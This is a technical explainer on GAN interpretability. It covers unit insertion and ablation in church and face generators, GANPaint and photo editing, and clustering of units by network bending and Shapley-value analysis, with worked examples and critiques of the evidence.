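Bau and colleagues also used insertion to study how an object depends on its surroundings. They set 20 door units in layer 4 of the church generator to their insertion values in a single cell of the feature maps, trying different positions in different images.

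In five example buildings, the new doors differ in size, orientation, material and style, and each one suits its building. The 20 units make a door appear, but they were set to the same values every time, so these differences must come from the rest of the feature maps.

In most positions, no door appeared. Insertion worked on buildings, particularly where there was already a window or visible brickwork, but not in the sky or on trees. Inserting the units where there was already a door made it larger.

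In 2020, Bau and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale, testing every position of the 8×8 grid in 10,000 images (640,000 insertions) and counting the new door pixels. They chose the units by IoU and set each one to its 1% threshold instead of its average value for doors. Again, doors were easy to add to buildings, especially on top of a window, and nearly impossible to add to trees or sky. The result therefore does not depend on one particular way of choosing the units or their values.

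The segmentation model could be responsible for some of the failures. It was trained on real photographs, so it might not recognise a door floating in the sky. But an earlier measurement, which does not rely on the model's labels, supports the same conclusion.

Bau and colleagues measured how much the inserted values changed the feature maps in later layers. Some units have larger values than others, so they divided the change in each unit by the average size of that unit's values. The change grew after layer 4 and peaked in layer 12. In layer 14, the last feature maps before the image's colours, it was larger for insertions near buildings than near trees or sky.

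The insertion was identical everywhere, so the difference must arise when the later layers combine it with the surrounding values. High values in the door units of layer 4 therefore produce a door only if the later layers turn them into one, which depends on the context.

Bau and colleagues say they do not know how the later layers suppress the door. The suppression seems to depend partly on the other units in the same cell, because setting all 512 units there to their average values for doors, which overwrites any sky or tree values, tends to produce a door much more reliably. However, the optimisation has to select positions where this works, so it apparently sometimes fails too, perhaps because the neighbouring cells still belong to sky or trees.

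The 2020 paper concludes that the generator has learned a structure that prevents nonsensical results such as a door in the sky. The experiments also fit a weaker claim, that the generator never learned to draw doors in the sky and has no specific mechanism for blocking them. The training photographs contain no such doors, so the later layers were never trained to turn door values into a door there.

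### Painting with units

Bau and colleagues built a web tool, GANPaint, that uses ablation and insertion to edit generated images. The user selects an object, such as a tree, dome or door, and brushes over part of the image. Drawing inserts the 20 units associated with that object at the brushed positions, and erasing ablates them there. In one example, a user adds a dome to a church and it replaces the steeple.

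The user decides what to add and roughly where, but the later layers produce the object's shape and appearance because the cells of layer 4 are too large for the brush to set an exact outline. The limits found in the door experiment also apply, so brushing a door onto the sky usually has no effect. Bau and colleagues warn that GANPaint does not always do what the user wants.

### Editing a real photograph

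GANPaint edits a generated image by ablating or inserting units in the feature maps that the generator computed to make it. A photograph has no such feature maps. *Semantic Photo Manipulation with a Generative Image Prior* (Bau, Strobelt and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to photographs by first finding feature maps from which the generator produces a similar picture.

A separate network, the encoder, first estimates the values of layer 4 from the photograph. This layer has 512 maps of 8×8 cells, or 32,768 numbers. Gradient descent then improves the estimate by reducing the difference between the photograph and the generated image, both in pixel colours and in the internal features of an image classifier. Adjusting the values of the layers before layer 4 and letting the generator compute layer 4 from them works better, because the result stays closer to feature maps that the generator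 could produce itself.

For images made by the generator itself, this search recovers values that have a correlation of more than 99.9% with the true ones, and the reproduced image is indistinguishable from the original.

Real photographs are much harder to reproduce. The church generator leaves out people and vehicles, and a bedroom generator leaves out certain decorations. In an example from Zhu (2022), *Image Editing with Optimization (part II)*, lecture slides by one of the researchers, the reproduction of a room is missing the microwave, the lamp, the stove, a window, and the table and chairs. Since the search works so well on generated images, these objects are missing mostly because the generator can't draw them. If a user edited such a reproduction directly, the result would be missing them too.

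#### Making the edit

The edit itself uses a single formula for both adding and removing:

$$\mathbf{r}_e = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{r} + \alpha\, s\,\mathbf{k}$$

Here α is 1 for the chosen units inside the brushed region and 0 everywhere else, and **k** again contains the average values for the object. The number *s* sets the strength. Setting *s* to 0 ablates the units and removes the object, and setting it above 0 inserts the units.

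The user can also change the appearance of an object by taking **k** from a reference image instead of the overall average. Bau and colleagues average the positive values of each relevant unit in that image and set everything else in **k** to zero. This can give a tree the foliage of another season. The method works better for some objects than for others. For example, they could vary the shape of a dome but not its colour.

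#### Restoring the lost detail

To restore the photograph's details, Bau and colleagues adapt the generator to that one picture. They change only the later layers, which produce fine detail. The early layers determine which objects are present and where, so if they changed too, the door units might no longer correspond to doors.

They first tried adjusting the weights of the later layers. The generator then reproduced the photograph but became too sensitive, so that small changes to the feature maps caused visible faults. Instead, they keep all the weights fixed and multiply each value in the later feature maps by 1 + *d*, where *d* is a small correction. An additional small network learns these corrections by reducing

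$$\text{loss} = \bigl\lVert (\mathbf{x}' - \mathbf{x}) \odot (1-\text{mask}) \bigr\rVert_1 + 0.1 \sum_i \lVert d_i \rVert^2$$

Here, **x** is the photograph and **x**′ is the adapted generator's version of the edited image. The mask is 1 inside the brushed region and 0 outside it, so the first term adds up the differences from the photograph only where the user did not edit. The second term keeps the corrections small.

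The result does not have to match the photograph inside the brushed region, so the generator can add a new door there while the surrounding wall returns to its original appearance. Cars and lampposts outside the region also return, even though the church generator does not produce them on its own.

The adaptation takes 1,000 steps and just under 30 seconds on one graphics processor. In a test without any edit, the result had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 30.6 decibels, or a typical error of about 3% of the full brightness range. Stopping after 100 steps gave 24.6 decibels, or an error of about 6%. The adaptation has to run again after each edit, so the tool shows a quick preview from a generator whose weights it fitted to the photograph once, at the start.

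#### Comparing the results

Bau and colleagues asked 206 online workers which of two versions of an edited photograph looked more realistic. One version always came from the full method and the other from an alternative. They collected 1,200 comparisons for each alternative, using 20 edited images. Four of the alternatives used the traditional approach of cutting the edited region out of the generated image and blending it into the original photograph.

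| Alternative | Workers who preferred it to the full method |
|---|---|
| Blending by colour transfer | 16.8% |
| Error-tolerant blending | 43.6% |
| Poisson blending | 44.2% |
| Laplacian pyramid blending | 47.2% |
| Generator without adaptation | 37.4% |
| Generator with its weights fitted to the photograph | 33.1% |

The adapted generator has a clear advantage over the unadapted one. The measured advantage is probably an underestimate, because the workers saw the unadapted generator's version of the edit as the example of what to insert, which may have made them favour it. The advantage over Laplacian blending is small. Even with 1,200 independent comparisons, a result of 47.2% would be only just distinguishable from an even split, and these comparisons were not fully independent because they all used the same 20 images. In the examples, the adapted generator preserves sharp edges where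 a new dome meets an old building, while the blending methods treat sharp and soft boundaries alike.

According to Zhu, later methods also adjust the generator to fit the photograph. Pan and colleagues did this in 2020 with BigGAN, another generator design, and Roich and colleagues in 2021 with StyleGAN. Zhu warns that reproducing a photograph well does not guarantee that edits to it will work.

The adaptation cannot correct a poor choice of units either. When Bau and colleagues set the chair units to zero to remove the chairs from a room, distorted pieces resembling chair legs remained on the floor. These pieces came from units that the edit had left on, and they were in the edited region, where the adaptation does not fit the image to the photograph.

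## Grouping units without labels by clustering

Dissection and the average causal effect both require a segmentation model that works on the generator's images. An artist who trains a generator on a collection of drawings has no such model, and Broad and colleagues point out that few individuals or organisations can afford to label a large collection. Clustering sorts the units into groups by similarity, without labels. A person then changes one group at a time and looks at the images to see what that group does.

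The groups depend on how the algorithm measures similarity. Network bending, which Broad and colleagues first published in May 2020, groups units that are active in the same parts of the image. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues group units that contribute to the same pixels. They measure these contributions with Multiperturbation Shapley-value Analysis (MSA).

### Grouping units by where they are active

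*Expanding the Generative Space* (2024), Broad's doctoral thesis, traces the idea of grouping units to earlier experiments in which he changed random selections of units in a layer. Some selections had a strong and recognisable effect that he could not get from any single unit. He also wanted to group units because the StyleGAN2 face generator has 5,056 of them, far too many for a person to control one by one.

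Comparing feature maps cell by cell would be a crude way to find similar units. If two units both outlined the eyes but one map was shifted by a cell, many of the values would differ. At 1024×1024, each map also has more than a million values. Broad and colleagues therefore reduce every map to 10 numbers and compare those. They treat each layer separately:

1. Generate 1,000 images for training and 100 for testing, and save the feature maps of every unit. A layer with 512 units gives 512,000 training maps.
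2. Train a small convolutional network, the classifier, to recognise which unit a map came from. The classifier has to squeeze each map into 10 numbers before it gives its answer.
3. Discard the classifier's last step, so that its output is the 10 numbers.
4. Calculate the 10 numbers for every unit, either from one image or as an average over 1,000 images.
5. Group the units whose numbers are close together, using an algorithm called k-means.

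The classifier first shrinks the map until it has 4×4 cells with 50 channels, or 800 values. It needs one block of layers to do this for an 8×8 map and eight blocks for a 1024×1024 map. It then turns the 800 values into a list **v** of 10 numbers, and from these it calculates the probability that the map *X* came from unit *j*:

$$p(j \mid X) = \frac{e^{\,w_j \cdot v + b_j}}{\sum_m e^{\,w_m \cdot v + b_m}}$$

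Here *w<sub>j</sub>* and *b<sub>j</sub>* are weights that the classifier learns for unit *j*, and the sum runs over all units in the layer. Training raises the probability of the correct unit. But if two units produce nearly identical maps, their 10 numbers are also nearly identical, and the classifier cannot distinguish them.

The classifier's mistakes are useful because a classifier that recognised all 512 units perfectly could place them all far apart, leaving no groups to find. Broad and colleagues expected and wanted the narrow bottleneck to reduce accuracy, because it forces the classifier to give similar numbers to maps with similar spatial patterns. The bottleneck's short list of numbers also suits k-means, which works poorly on long lists.

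The classifier can use anything that helps identify a unit, though. It may rely on the strength of the activity or the fineness of its pattern, as well as its location. Two units that are both active at the eyes could end up in different clusters if one has much higher values.

#### How k-means forms the groups

K-means requires the user to choose the number of clusters, *k*, in advance. It then looks for the grouping that minimises

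$$\sum_{c=1}^{k}\;\sum_{u \in c} \lVert v_u - m_c \rVert^2$$

where *v<sub>u</sub>* is the list of numbers for unit *u* and *m<sub>c</sub>* is the average list of the units in cluster *c*, called the centre.

Suppose four units have only two numbers each: A is (1, 1), B is (2, 1), C is (8, 7) and D is (9, 9). With *k* = 2, the algorithm picks two units at random as the first centres, say A and B. It then assigns each unit to the nearer centre, so A is alone in one cluster and B, C and D are in the other. The centre of the second cluster moves to the average of its three members, (6.3, 5.7). B is now closer to A, so it joins A's cluster. The new centres are (1.5, 1) and (8.5, 8). No unit changes cluster after that, so the algorithm stops with A and B in one group and C and D in the other.

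In larger problems, a different random start can lead to a different result. Broad and colleagues do not report whether repeating the procedure produces the same clusters.

#### From 5,056 units to 68 clusters

The table shows the number of clusters in each layer of the face generator, which makes 1024×1024 images.

| Feature-map resolution | Layers | Units per layer | Clusters per layer | Average units per cluster |
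|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 to 64×64 | 8 | 512 | 5 | 102 |
| 128×128 | 2 | 256 | 4 | 64 |
| 256×256 | 2 | 128 | 4 | 32 |
| 512×512 | 2 | 64 | 3 | 21 |
| 1024×1024 | 2 | 32 | 3 | 11 |

The 16 layers have 5,056 units and 68 clusters in total. The generators for churches and cats have only the first 12 layers, which gives 4,864 units and 56 clusters.

A person can try 68 clusters in an afternoon, but the clusters are large. In the conference-room generator that Bau and colleagues dissected, units in a single layer matched 43 concepts. If a StyleGAN2 layer is similarly varied, each of its five clusters must combine several functions. K-means also assigns every unit to a cluster, including units that don't fit well in any of them.

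#### One image or a thousand

Clustering for one image uses only the feature maps that the generator produced for that image. Broad and colleagues suggest this for users who want precise control over a particular picture, such as the generator's closest reproduction of a real person's face. They kept the classifiers small partly so that users could compute these clusters quickly.

For general use, they average each unit's 10 numbers over 1,000 random images and cluster the averages. Each cluster then contains the same units for every image, so a user can apply the same edit to many new faces or to all the frames of an animation. If each image is clustered separately, the second cluster may contain quite different units from one image to the next.

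Averaging also reduces the effect of coincidences. If a tree stands in front of a door, tree units and door units may be active in the same place, and clustering from that image alone could group them together. A single image also gives no information about objects missing from it. In a picture without trees, the tree units may have almost blank maps and be grouped with other inactive units, whatever those units do.

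The averages should work best when the same things always appear in the same place, as eyes do in closely cropped portraits. Trees and cars can appear almost anywhere near the ground in photographs of churches, so the averages for tree units and car units may be hard to tell apart. One image with a tree on the left and a car on the right could separate them better. Broad and colleagues did not compare the two kinds of clustering, so these advantages are inferred from how the calculation works.

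#### Do the clusters mean anything?

In the face generator, Broad and colleagues found clusters that affected features such as the eyes, the nose and the highlights on the skin. They also found clusters that affected the contrast of the whole picture, a property that dissection has no label for.

They also applied the method to music, using a variational autoencoder (VAE), another type of generative network, trained on spectrograms, which are images showing the frequencies in a sound over time. They grouped 960 units in four layers into 18 clusters. One cluster affected the transients, the short bursts at the start of sounds, and another affected low and middle frequencies. Broad says in his thesis that a software fault made the audio very noisy, so the evidence comes mainly from looking at the spectrograms.

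The researchers judged all these results by eye, and Broad acknowledges that this limits how far the evaluation can be relied on. A comparison with random groups of the same size would be particularly useful, because random selections sometimes produced recognisable effects in his early experiments. Without it, it is hard to know how much of the success comes from the clustering and how much from changing about a hundred units at once. The comparison would be easy to make, because random selection is already one of the options for choosing units in network bending, according to *Active Divergence with Generative Deep Learning* (Broad, Berns and colleagues, 2021), a survey of ways to make generators depart from their training data.

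### Measuring what each unit contributes

Grouping units by their effect on the image requires measuring each unit's contribution, which is difficult when units are redundant. If units A and B can each produce the same tree of 100 pixels, ablating only one removes nothing, so neither seems to contribute.

The *Shapley value* solves this problem by testing each unit in many combinations. Lloyd Shapley devised it in the 1950s to divide the gains of a cooperative game fairly among its players. In a generator, the players are the units. To calculate the value, researchers switch all the units off, switch them on one at a time, and measure how much each unit adds when it comes on. They then average each unit's additions over all possible orders.

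| Order | Pixels added by A | Pixels added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 100 | 0 |
| B, then A | 0 | 100 |
| Average | 50 | 50 |

Each unit therefore gets credit for half of the tree. If ten units could each produce it, each would get credit for 10 pixels.

In general, let *V*(*S*) be the output when only the units in the set *S* are on. The Shapley value of unit *i* among *n* units is

$$\gamma_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{R} \bigl[\,V(S_i(R) \cup \{i\}) - V(S_i(R))\,\bigr]$$

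Here *R* runs through all *n*! orders, and *S<sub>i</sub>*(*R*) is the set of units that are turned on before unit *i* in *R*. The expression in square brackets is what unit *i* adds in that order.

The Shapley value is the only method of division with all four of these properties:

- The shares of all units add up to the total, as the two shares of 50 add up to 100 pixels.
- Two units that add the same amount to every possible set get equal shares.
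- A unit that never adds anything gets zero.
- If *V* is the sum of two measures, such as tree pixels and door pixels, a unit's share is the sum of its shares for each measure.

Two units can have equal shares without being redundant. If A and B can produce the tree only together, whichever is switched on second adds all 100 pixels, so each again averages 50. Ablating either unit would then remove the whole tree, whereas ablating one of two redundant units would remove nothing. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that individual contributions cannot reveal such dependencies. They leave the analysis of pairs of units, which MSA also allows, for later work. The difference matters less for clustering, because in both cases the two units contribute to the same tree and belong in the same group.

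Ghorbani and Zou had already calculated Shapley values for single units of image classifiers in *Neuron Shapley* (2020). They found that a small number of units were critical for each class of image, and that removing the top 40 for a class sharply reduced the classifier's ability to recognise it. Their value *V* was a single number, such as the accuracy for one class, which is enough to rank the units by importance but does not show which part of an image a unit affects.

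### Grouping units by what they contribute to each pixel

Dixit and colleagues extend the calculation to every pixel. Their *V*(*S*) is a set of images, and they subtract one set from another pixel by pixel. This gives each unit a contribution map, which they call a *Shapley Mode*, showing how much the unit raises or lowers the red, green and blue values at every position. The maps of all the units add up to the difference between the finished images and the images with every unit off.

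They tested the method on a DCGAN with 1,987 units in six layers, which they trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. They chose this simple network over StyleGAN because they wanted only to show that the method could work. They used ablation, which switches units off, to calculate the units' contributions to 32 randomly generated faces.

#### Sampling the orders

The 1,987 units can be switched on in more than 10^5,600 different orders, so Dixit and colleagues use a random sample of orders. For each sampled order, they switch on the units one by one and generate the 32 faces again at each of the 1,987 steps. Each order gives one estimate of every unit's contribution, and the average over the sample has no systematic error.

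The estimate's random error depends on how many orders are sampled. In the example of A and B, each order gives A either 100 pixels or none. After 100 random orders, the estimate for A would typically be within about 5 pixels of the correct 50. Dixit and colleagues do not state how many orders they used for the face generator.

Because the orders are random, a unit is equally likely to be turned on at any position, so in half of the orders, more than half of the other units are still off. The generator is then unlikely to produce anything resembling a face. The unit's contribution map therefore includes its effect in a badly damaged network. Someone editing an image usually leaves most of the units on, so the map may not predict exactly what happens when they ablate the unit.

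#### From contribution maps to clusters

The contribution maps show that units in the first layer contribute to large facial features, while those in later layers contribute to edges and textures. The last layer has three units, which produce the red, green and blue channels. This order matches the results of dissection, although Dixit and colleagues used no labelled concepts.

To group the units, Dixit and colleagues calculated the correlation between the contribution maps of every pair, almost two million in all. A correlation of 1 means that two maps have the same pattern, even if one is stronger. A correlation of 0 means that they have no linear relationship, and −1 means that one map is high exactly where the other is low. The researchers then removed the minus signs, so −0.8 became 0.8, and treated the results as the strengths of links in a network of units.

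They then applied the Louvain algorithm, which finds groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. It starts with every unit in its own group and moves units between groups as long as this increases a score called *modularity*. Modularity is the share of all link strength that lies inside the groups, minus the share expected if the links were random but each unit kept its total link strength. The algorithm then treats each group as a single unit and repeats the process.

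Suppose the links between A and B and between C and D are 0.9 each, and the other four links are 0.1 each. Grouping A with B and C with D places 1.8 of the total 2.2 inside the groups, or 82%. The expected share is 50%, so the modularity is 0.32. Putting all four units in one group gives 0, and leaving each on its own gives −0.25, so the algorithm selects the two pairs.

Dixit and colleagues chose this approach after finding k-means, t-SNE and DBSCAN "ineffective", though they do not say how they measured this. DBSCAN groups points that lie in dense regions, while t-SNE is normally used to plot complicated data in two dimensions and does not form clusters by itself. Dixit and colleagues suggest that the methods may have failed because each map contains many values, because the contributions are nonlinear, or because many contributions may be close to zero.

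Broad and colleagues used k-means successfully, but only after reducing each unit to 10 numbers. A contribution map has far more values, for example 393,216 per unit if the faces had 64×64 pixels. K-means also depends on the strength of the contributions, so it could group many weak units together because all their values are near zero. Correlation avoids this problem because it ignores overall strength. K-means might therefore have worked on shortened or rescaled maps.

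#### Removing hair, teeth and eyes

Dixit and colleagues removed some of the clusters and compared the faces before and after. They illustrate the results with four examples.

| Cluster removed | Result |
|---|---|
| Brown hair | The person has blond hair |
| Blond hair | The person has brown hair |
| Teeth | An open smile becomes a smile with closed lips |
| Eyes and teeth | The lips close, but an unrealistic dark shape appears around the eyes |

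They conclude that the generator uses separate groups of units for different hair colours. They also suggest that some features are easier to replace than others because they have simple alternatives. Hair can have another colour and a smile can have closed lips, but a face has no simple alternative to eyes. Bau and colleagues similarly suggest that essential objects are harder to remove from a scene than optional ones, but neither suggestion has been tested.

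They attribute the realistic smiles to adversarial training, but they did not test this explanation either. In normal GAN training, the discriminator sees only images from the complete generator, so training does not directly reward the generator for coping with missing units. A simpler explanation is that the remaining units already produce lips, and the teeth units only add teeth between them.

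One test would be to train the same architecture without adversarial training, for example as part of a VAE, and then remove its teeth cluster. If closed-lip smiles appeared too, adversarial training could not be the only cause. Dixit and colleagues could also have passed the edited faces to the discriminator to see whether its scores fell.

The four examples do not show how often each change occurs, or whether removing the teeth cluster also alters the hair or the background in other faces. Researchers measured this kind of selectivity for image classifiers in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021). They grouped neurons by their weights or their activity, disconnected one group at a time and calculated the loss of accuracy for every class:

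$$\Delta(\theta, c, i) = \mathrm{Acc}(\theta, \mathrm{test}_i) - \mathrm{Acc}(\mathcal{M}(\theta, c), \mathrm{test}_i)$$

Here *θ* is the intact network, 𝓜(*θ*, *c*) is the network without group *c*, and test<sub>*i*</sub> contains the test images of class *i*. A group would be specialised in dogs if removing it reduced accuracy by 30 points for dogs and by 1 point for every other class. The equivalent test for a face generator would be to generate thousands of images with and without the teeth cluster, then count how many lose their teeth and how many change in other ways. Counting these changes requires a model that recognises teeth, so labels would still be useful for checking clusters found without them.

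### Comparing the two methods

| | Network bending | MSA |
|---|---|---|
| Units count as similar if | they are active in similar places | they affect similar pixels |
| Generator | StyleGAN2 (faces, churches, cats) | DCGAN (faces) |
| Images used | 1,000 for training the classifiers, 1,000 for the averages | 32 |
| Units compared | within one layer | across all layers |
| Values per unit | 10 | one for every pixel and colour in the 32 images |
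| Number of clusters | chosen in advance | found by the algorithm |

#### Activity and contribution

Network bending, like dissection, relies on activity, so it might put a unit in the eye cluster even if the unit has little influence on the image. MSA provides better evidence that the units in a cluster affect the eyes, because it would give such a unit a contribution close to zero.

MSA can also group units from different layers, because every contribution map has the same dimensions as the images. Network bending trains a separate classifier for each layer, so the 10 numbers from one classifier have no fixed relation to those from another. If several layers contribute to the eyes, each has its own eye cluster, and the user has to work out which clusters belong together.

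Network bending has the advantage of averaging over 1,000 images, which cover much more variety than 32 faces. If only one of the 32 people wears glasses, the evidence for a glasses cluster comes from a single picture.

#### Ignoring the sign of a correlation

Dixit and colleagues remove the minus signs, so they treat units with opposite effects as similar. The units below illustrate this in a four-pixel image, with two pixels of hair and two of background. Positive numbers mean a pixel gets brighter and negative numbers mean it gets darker.

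| Unit | Hair | Background | Correlation with A | Without the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | −4, −4 | 0, 0 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 0, 0 | 4, 4 | −1 | 1 |

Units A and B both affect the hair, so someone looking for everything that influences hair would want them in the same cluster. But one brightens the hair by as much as the other darkens it, so if their effects add up, removing both leaves the hair unchanged. A user who saw no change could wrongly conclude that the cluster doesn't affect hair.

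Unit C affects only the background, but it also has a correlation of −1 with A, because its map is high exactly where A's is low. Ignoring the sign gives A and C the highest possible similarity even though they share no pixels. The problem is serious only when the two regions together cover most of the image. For two separate regions that each cover a tenth of the image, the correlation is −0.11.

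Brown and blond hair form separate clusters. If their units had pushed the same pixels in opposite directions, ignoring the sign would have tended to merge them, so the two clusters more likely contribute to different people among the 32 faces.

Network bending clusters units using only their feature maps, so it does not account for the sign of a unit's effect. A unit that brightens the hair and one that darkens it can have the same activity and fall into the same cluster, so their effects can cancel in the same way.

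#### Choosing the number of clusters

Broad and colleagues use five, four or three clusters, with fewer in layers that have fewer units, but they do not explain these values. With too few clusters, unrelated functions share a cluster and a user cannot change them separately. With too many, units with the same function are split across clusters, and ablating one cluster may have little effect because the others compensate.

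The Louvain algorithm determines the number of clusters itself, which removes an arbitrary decision, but that number may not be the most useful one for editing. Maximising modularity can merge small groups in a large network, so a small set of units for earrings might end up in a larger cluster. Dixit and colleagues do not report how many clusters they found or how large they were.

#### Cost

Network bending requires up to 16 classifiers for each generator. Broad and colleagues trained them on a single GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card, but Broad describes the training as expensive and slow, especially for artists with limited hardware who want to use their own models. He adds that Oldfield and colleagues have since improved on the approach with tensor factorisation, which breaks the feature maps down into a smaller number of shared patterns.

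MSA needs no additional training, but it must run the generator a very large number of times. With 1,000 random orders, the face study would have required about two million steps, each producing 32 small faces. Dixit and colleagues do not report the face study's running time. Their largest experiment, on the language model Mixtral, took just under nine days on a powerful A100 processor, but Mixtral has 56 billion parameters, so that figure does not indicate how long a DCGAN would take.

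The contribution maps for a large image generator would also take up a lot of storage. For 32 images at 1024×1024, each map has about 100 million values, so the maps for all 5,056 units of the StyleGAN2 face generator would take up about two terabytes at four bytes per value. The 10 numbers per unit in network bending would take up about 200 kilobytes. Smaller copies of the images would reduce the storage, but the generator would still have to run as many times.

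## Scaling and ablating groups to change objects, textures and contrast

To change all the units of a cluster together, network bending inserts an extra step between two layers of the generator. In their survey, Broad and colleagues write out the calculation for a network with only two layers:

$$\text{unedited: } \sigma\bigl(W_2\,\sigma(W_1x+b_1)+b_2\bigr) \qquad \text{edited: } \sigma\bigl(W_2\,f(\sigma(W_1x+b_1),\,y)+b_2\bigr)$$

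Here *x* is the input, *W* the weights, *b* the added constants and *σ* the activation function. The inserted operation is *f*, and *y* is its setting, such as the number to multiply by. The edit leaves the weights and constants at their trained values and affects every image the generator makes until the user removes the operation.

### The operations

Broad and colleagues treat each feature map as a greyscale picture with values from −1 to 1, so most of their operations are ordinary image filters. The last column of the table shows the result of applying each operation to a row of five cells with the values −0.2, 0.1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0. Positions (*i*, *j*) are measured from the centre of the map, and any cells left empty in the examples become 0.

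| Operation | Formula | Result for the example row |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | *f*(*x*) = 0 · *x* | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Scaling by *p* | *f*(*x*) = *p* · *x* | *p* = 5: −1, 0.5, 4, 3, 0 |
| Inversion | *f*(*x*) = 1 − *x* | 1.2, 0.9, 0.2, 0.4, 1 |
| Thresholding at *t* | *f*(*x*) = 1 if *x* ≥ *t*, otherwise 0 | *t* = 0.5: 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Dilation with radius *r* | highest value within *r* cells | *r* = 1: 0.1, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 |
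| Erosion with radius *r* | lowest value within *r* cells | *r* = 1: −0.2, −0.2, 0.1, 0, 0 |
| Reflection | (*i*, *j*) moves to (−*i*, *j*) or (*i*, −*j*) | 0, 0.6, 0.8, 0.1, −0.2 |
| Translation | (*i*, *j*) moves to (*i* + *p<sub>x</sub>*, *j* + *p<sub>y</sub>*) | one cell right: 0, −0.2, 0.1, 0.8, 0.6 |
| Resizing by *k* | (*i*, *j*) moves to (*ki*, *kj*) | *k* = 0.5: 0, −0.2, 0.8, 0, 0 |
| Rotation by *θ* | (*i*, *j*) moves to (*i* cos *θ* − *j* sin *θ*, *i* sin *θ* + *j* cos *θ*) | 180°, middle row: 0, 0.6, 0.8, 0.1, −0.2 |

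Inversion turns every zero into 1, so a unit that was inactive across the whole image becomes active everywhere. Scaling by −1, which is easy to confuse with inversion, leaves zeros unchanged and turns 0.8 into −0.8.

Thresholding removes differences in strength, because 0.5 and 3 both become 1. StyleGAN2 doesn't limit its feature map values to between −1 and 1, so a threshold of 0.5 may mark almost every cell of a strong unit and none of a weak one.

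The radius in dilation and erosion is measured in cells of the map, not pixels of the finished image. A radius of 2 covers a neighbourhood five cells wide, which is more than half the width of an 8×8 map but a tiny fraction of the width of a 1024×1024 map. Broad and colleagues applied the same operations to all the units of one layer at a time in the face generator, including a 45° rotation, resizing by a factor of 0.6 and dilation with a radius of 2. The results differed widely from layer to layer.

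A user can apply an operation to a whole layer, one cluster or a random percentage of units, and can combine operations in different layers.

### Seven edits to a face

Broad and colleagues illustrate the clusters of the face generator with one unedited portrait and seven edited versions. Each edit changes a single cluster.

| Layer | Feature maps | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8×8 | Scaling by −1 | The facial features disappear |
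| 3 | 16×16 | Scaling by 5 | The layout of the face is deformed |
| 6 | 32×32 | Ablation | The eyes disappear |
| 6 | 32×32 | Dilation with radius 2 | The nose gets larger |
| 9 | 128×128 | Scaling by 5 | Textures and edges are distorted |
| 10 | 128×128 | Scaling by −1 | The highlights on the face are inverted |
| 15 | 1024×1024 | Scaling by 0.1 | The colours fade |

Edits in early layers change the face as a whole, and edits in later layers change its surface and colour. But the operation also differs from row to row, so the table alone doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the layer. Scaling one cluster in each layer by the same factor would be a fairer comparison.

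Dilating the nose cluster's feature maps gives the later layers a larger region of nose activity, from which they generate a larger nose. Applying the same filter to the finished picture would instead smear its bright pixels outwards. In a 1024×1024 image, each cell of a 32×32 map corresponds to a block of 32×32 pixels, so a radius of 2 can extend the active region by about 64 pixels on each side.

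The evidence is strongest for the eye cluster, because Broad and colleagues tested it with two opposite edits. When they ablated the cluster, the generator filled the gap with skin. For the video artwork *Disembodied gaze*, they ablated all the other clusters in the layer, and the eyes remained intact, surrounded by a texture resembling hair and skin. Within that layer, therefore, only the eye cluster is necessary for the eyes. The video moves gradually through many faces, so the effect is not limited to one portrait. The earlier layers were still working normally, though, so the cluster does not produce the eyes on its own.

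### Scaling near the output: colour, saturation and contrast

Near the end of the generator, the effect of scaling is almost simple arithmetic. The last step calculates each colour channel as a weighted sum of the units at that position. If **c**<sub>group</sub> is the part of the sum that comes from a cluster and **c**<sub>rest</sub> is everything else, scaling the cluster by *p* gives

$$\mathbf{c} = \mathbf{c}_{\text{rest}} + p\,\mathbf{c}_{\text{group}}$$

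A factor of 0.1 removes 90% of the cluster's share of the colour, and a factor of 5 adds four more shares of the same size. A factor of −1 removes the share and then subtracts it once more.

The visible effect depends on what the cluster contributes. *Saturation* is how far a colour is from grey, measured simply as the gap between its highest and lowest channels. *Contrast* is how much the light and dark parts of a picture differ in brightness. Suppose an image has a light pixel with red, green and blue values of 220, 160 and 130, and a dark pixel with values of 100, 60 and 50. If we measure brightness roughly by averaging the three channels, the light pixel has a brightness of 170 and the dark one 70.

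One cluster might contribute only colour, adding (50, −10, −40) to the light pixel and (30, −10, −20) to the dark one. Another might contribute only brightness, adding 50 to every channel of the light pixel and subtracting 50 from every channel of the dark one.

| Edit | Light pixel | Dark pixel | Channel gaps | Difference in brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 220, 160, 130 | 100, 60, 50 | 90 and 50 | 100 |
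| Colour cluster × 0.1 | 175, 169, 166 | 73, 69, 68 | 9 and 5 | 100 |
| Brightness cluster × 0.1 | 175, 115, 85 | 145, 105, 95 | 90 and 50 | 10 |
| Brightness cluster × −1 | 120, 60, 30 | 200, 160, 150 | 90 and 50 | −100 |

Scaling down the colour cluster makes both pixels almost grey but keeps the contrast between them, while scaling down the brightness cluster nearly removes the contrast but keeps the saturation. Scaling the brightness cluster by −1 makes the light pixel darker than the dark one, which resembles the inverted highlights in layer 10. Scaling the colour cluster by 5 would give the light pixel values of 420, 120 and −30. A screen can display only values from 0 to 255, so the red would be shown as 255 and the blue as 0.

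Broad and colleagues describe the edit in layer 15 in two ways. The text lists "overall image contrast" among the properties that the clusters control, while the caption says that scaling the cluster by 0.1 desaturates the image. The earlier conference version has the same discrepancy. Both descriptions could be correct, since a cluster may affect both colour and brightness.

Desaturation is the safer reading because the caption describes the actual picture. But the evidence is a single face, with no measurements of colour or brightness. Measuring the differences between the colour channels and the spread of brightness in a few hundred images, before and after the edit, would settle the question.

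The arithmetic is also only approximate for layer 15, because layer 16 and its activation function still come between the cluster and the final colours. StyleGAN2 also adds colour outputs from every resolution, and a cluster in the last layers affects only the finest. Karras and colleagues measured each resolution's contribution by how strongly its colour output varied over 1,024 random images. In a smaller version of the network, the finest resolution contributed so little that the result was essentially a sharpened 512×512 image. Its contribution grew considerably after they doubled the number of feature maps at resolutions of 64×64 and above. Scaling a cluster at 1024×1024 would therefore change much less in the smaller network than in the larger one.

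### Scaling in the middle layers

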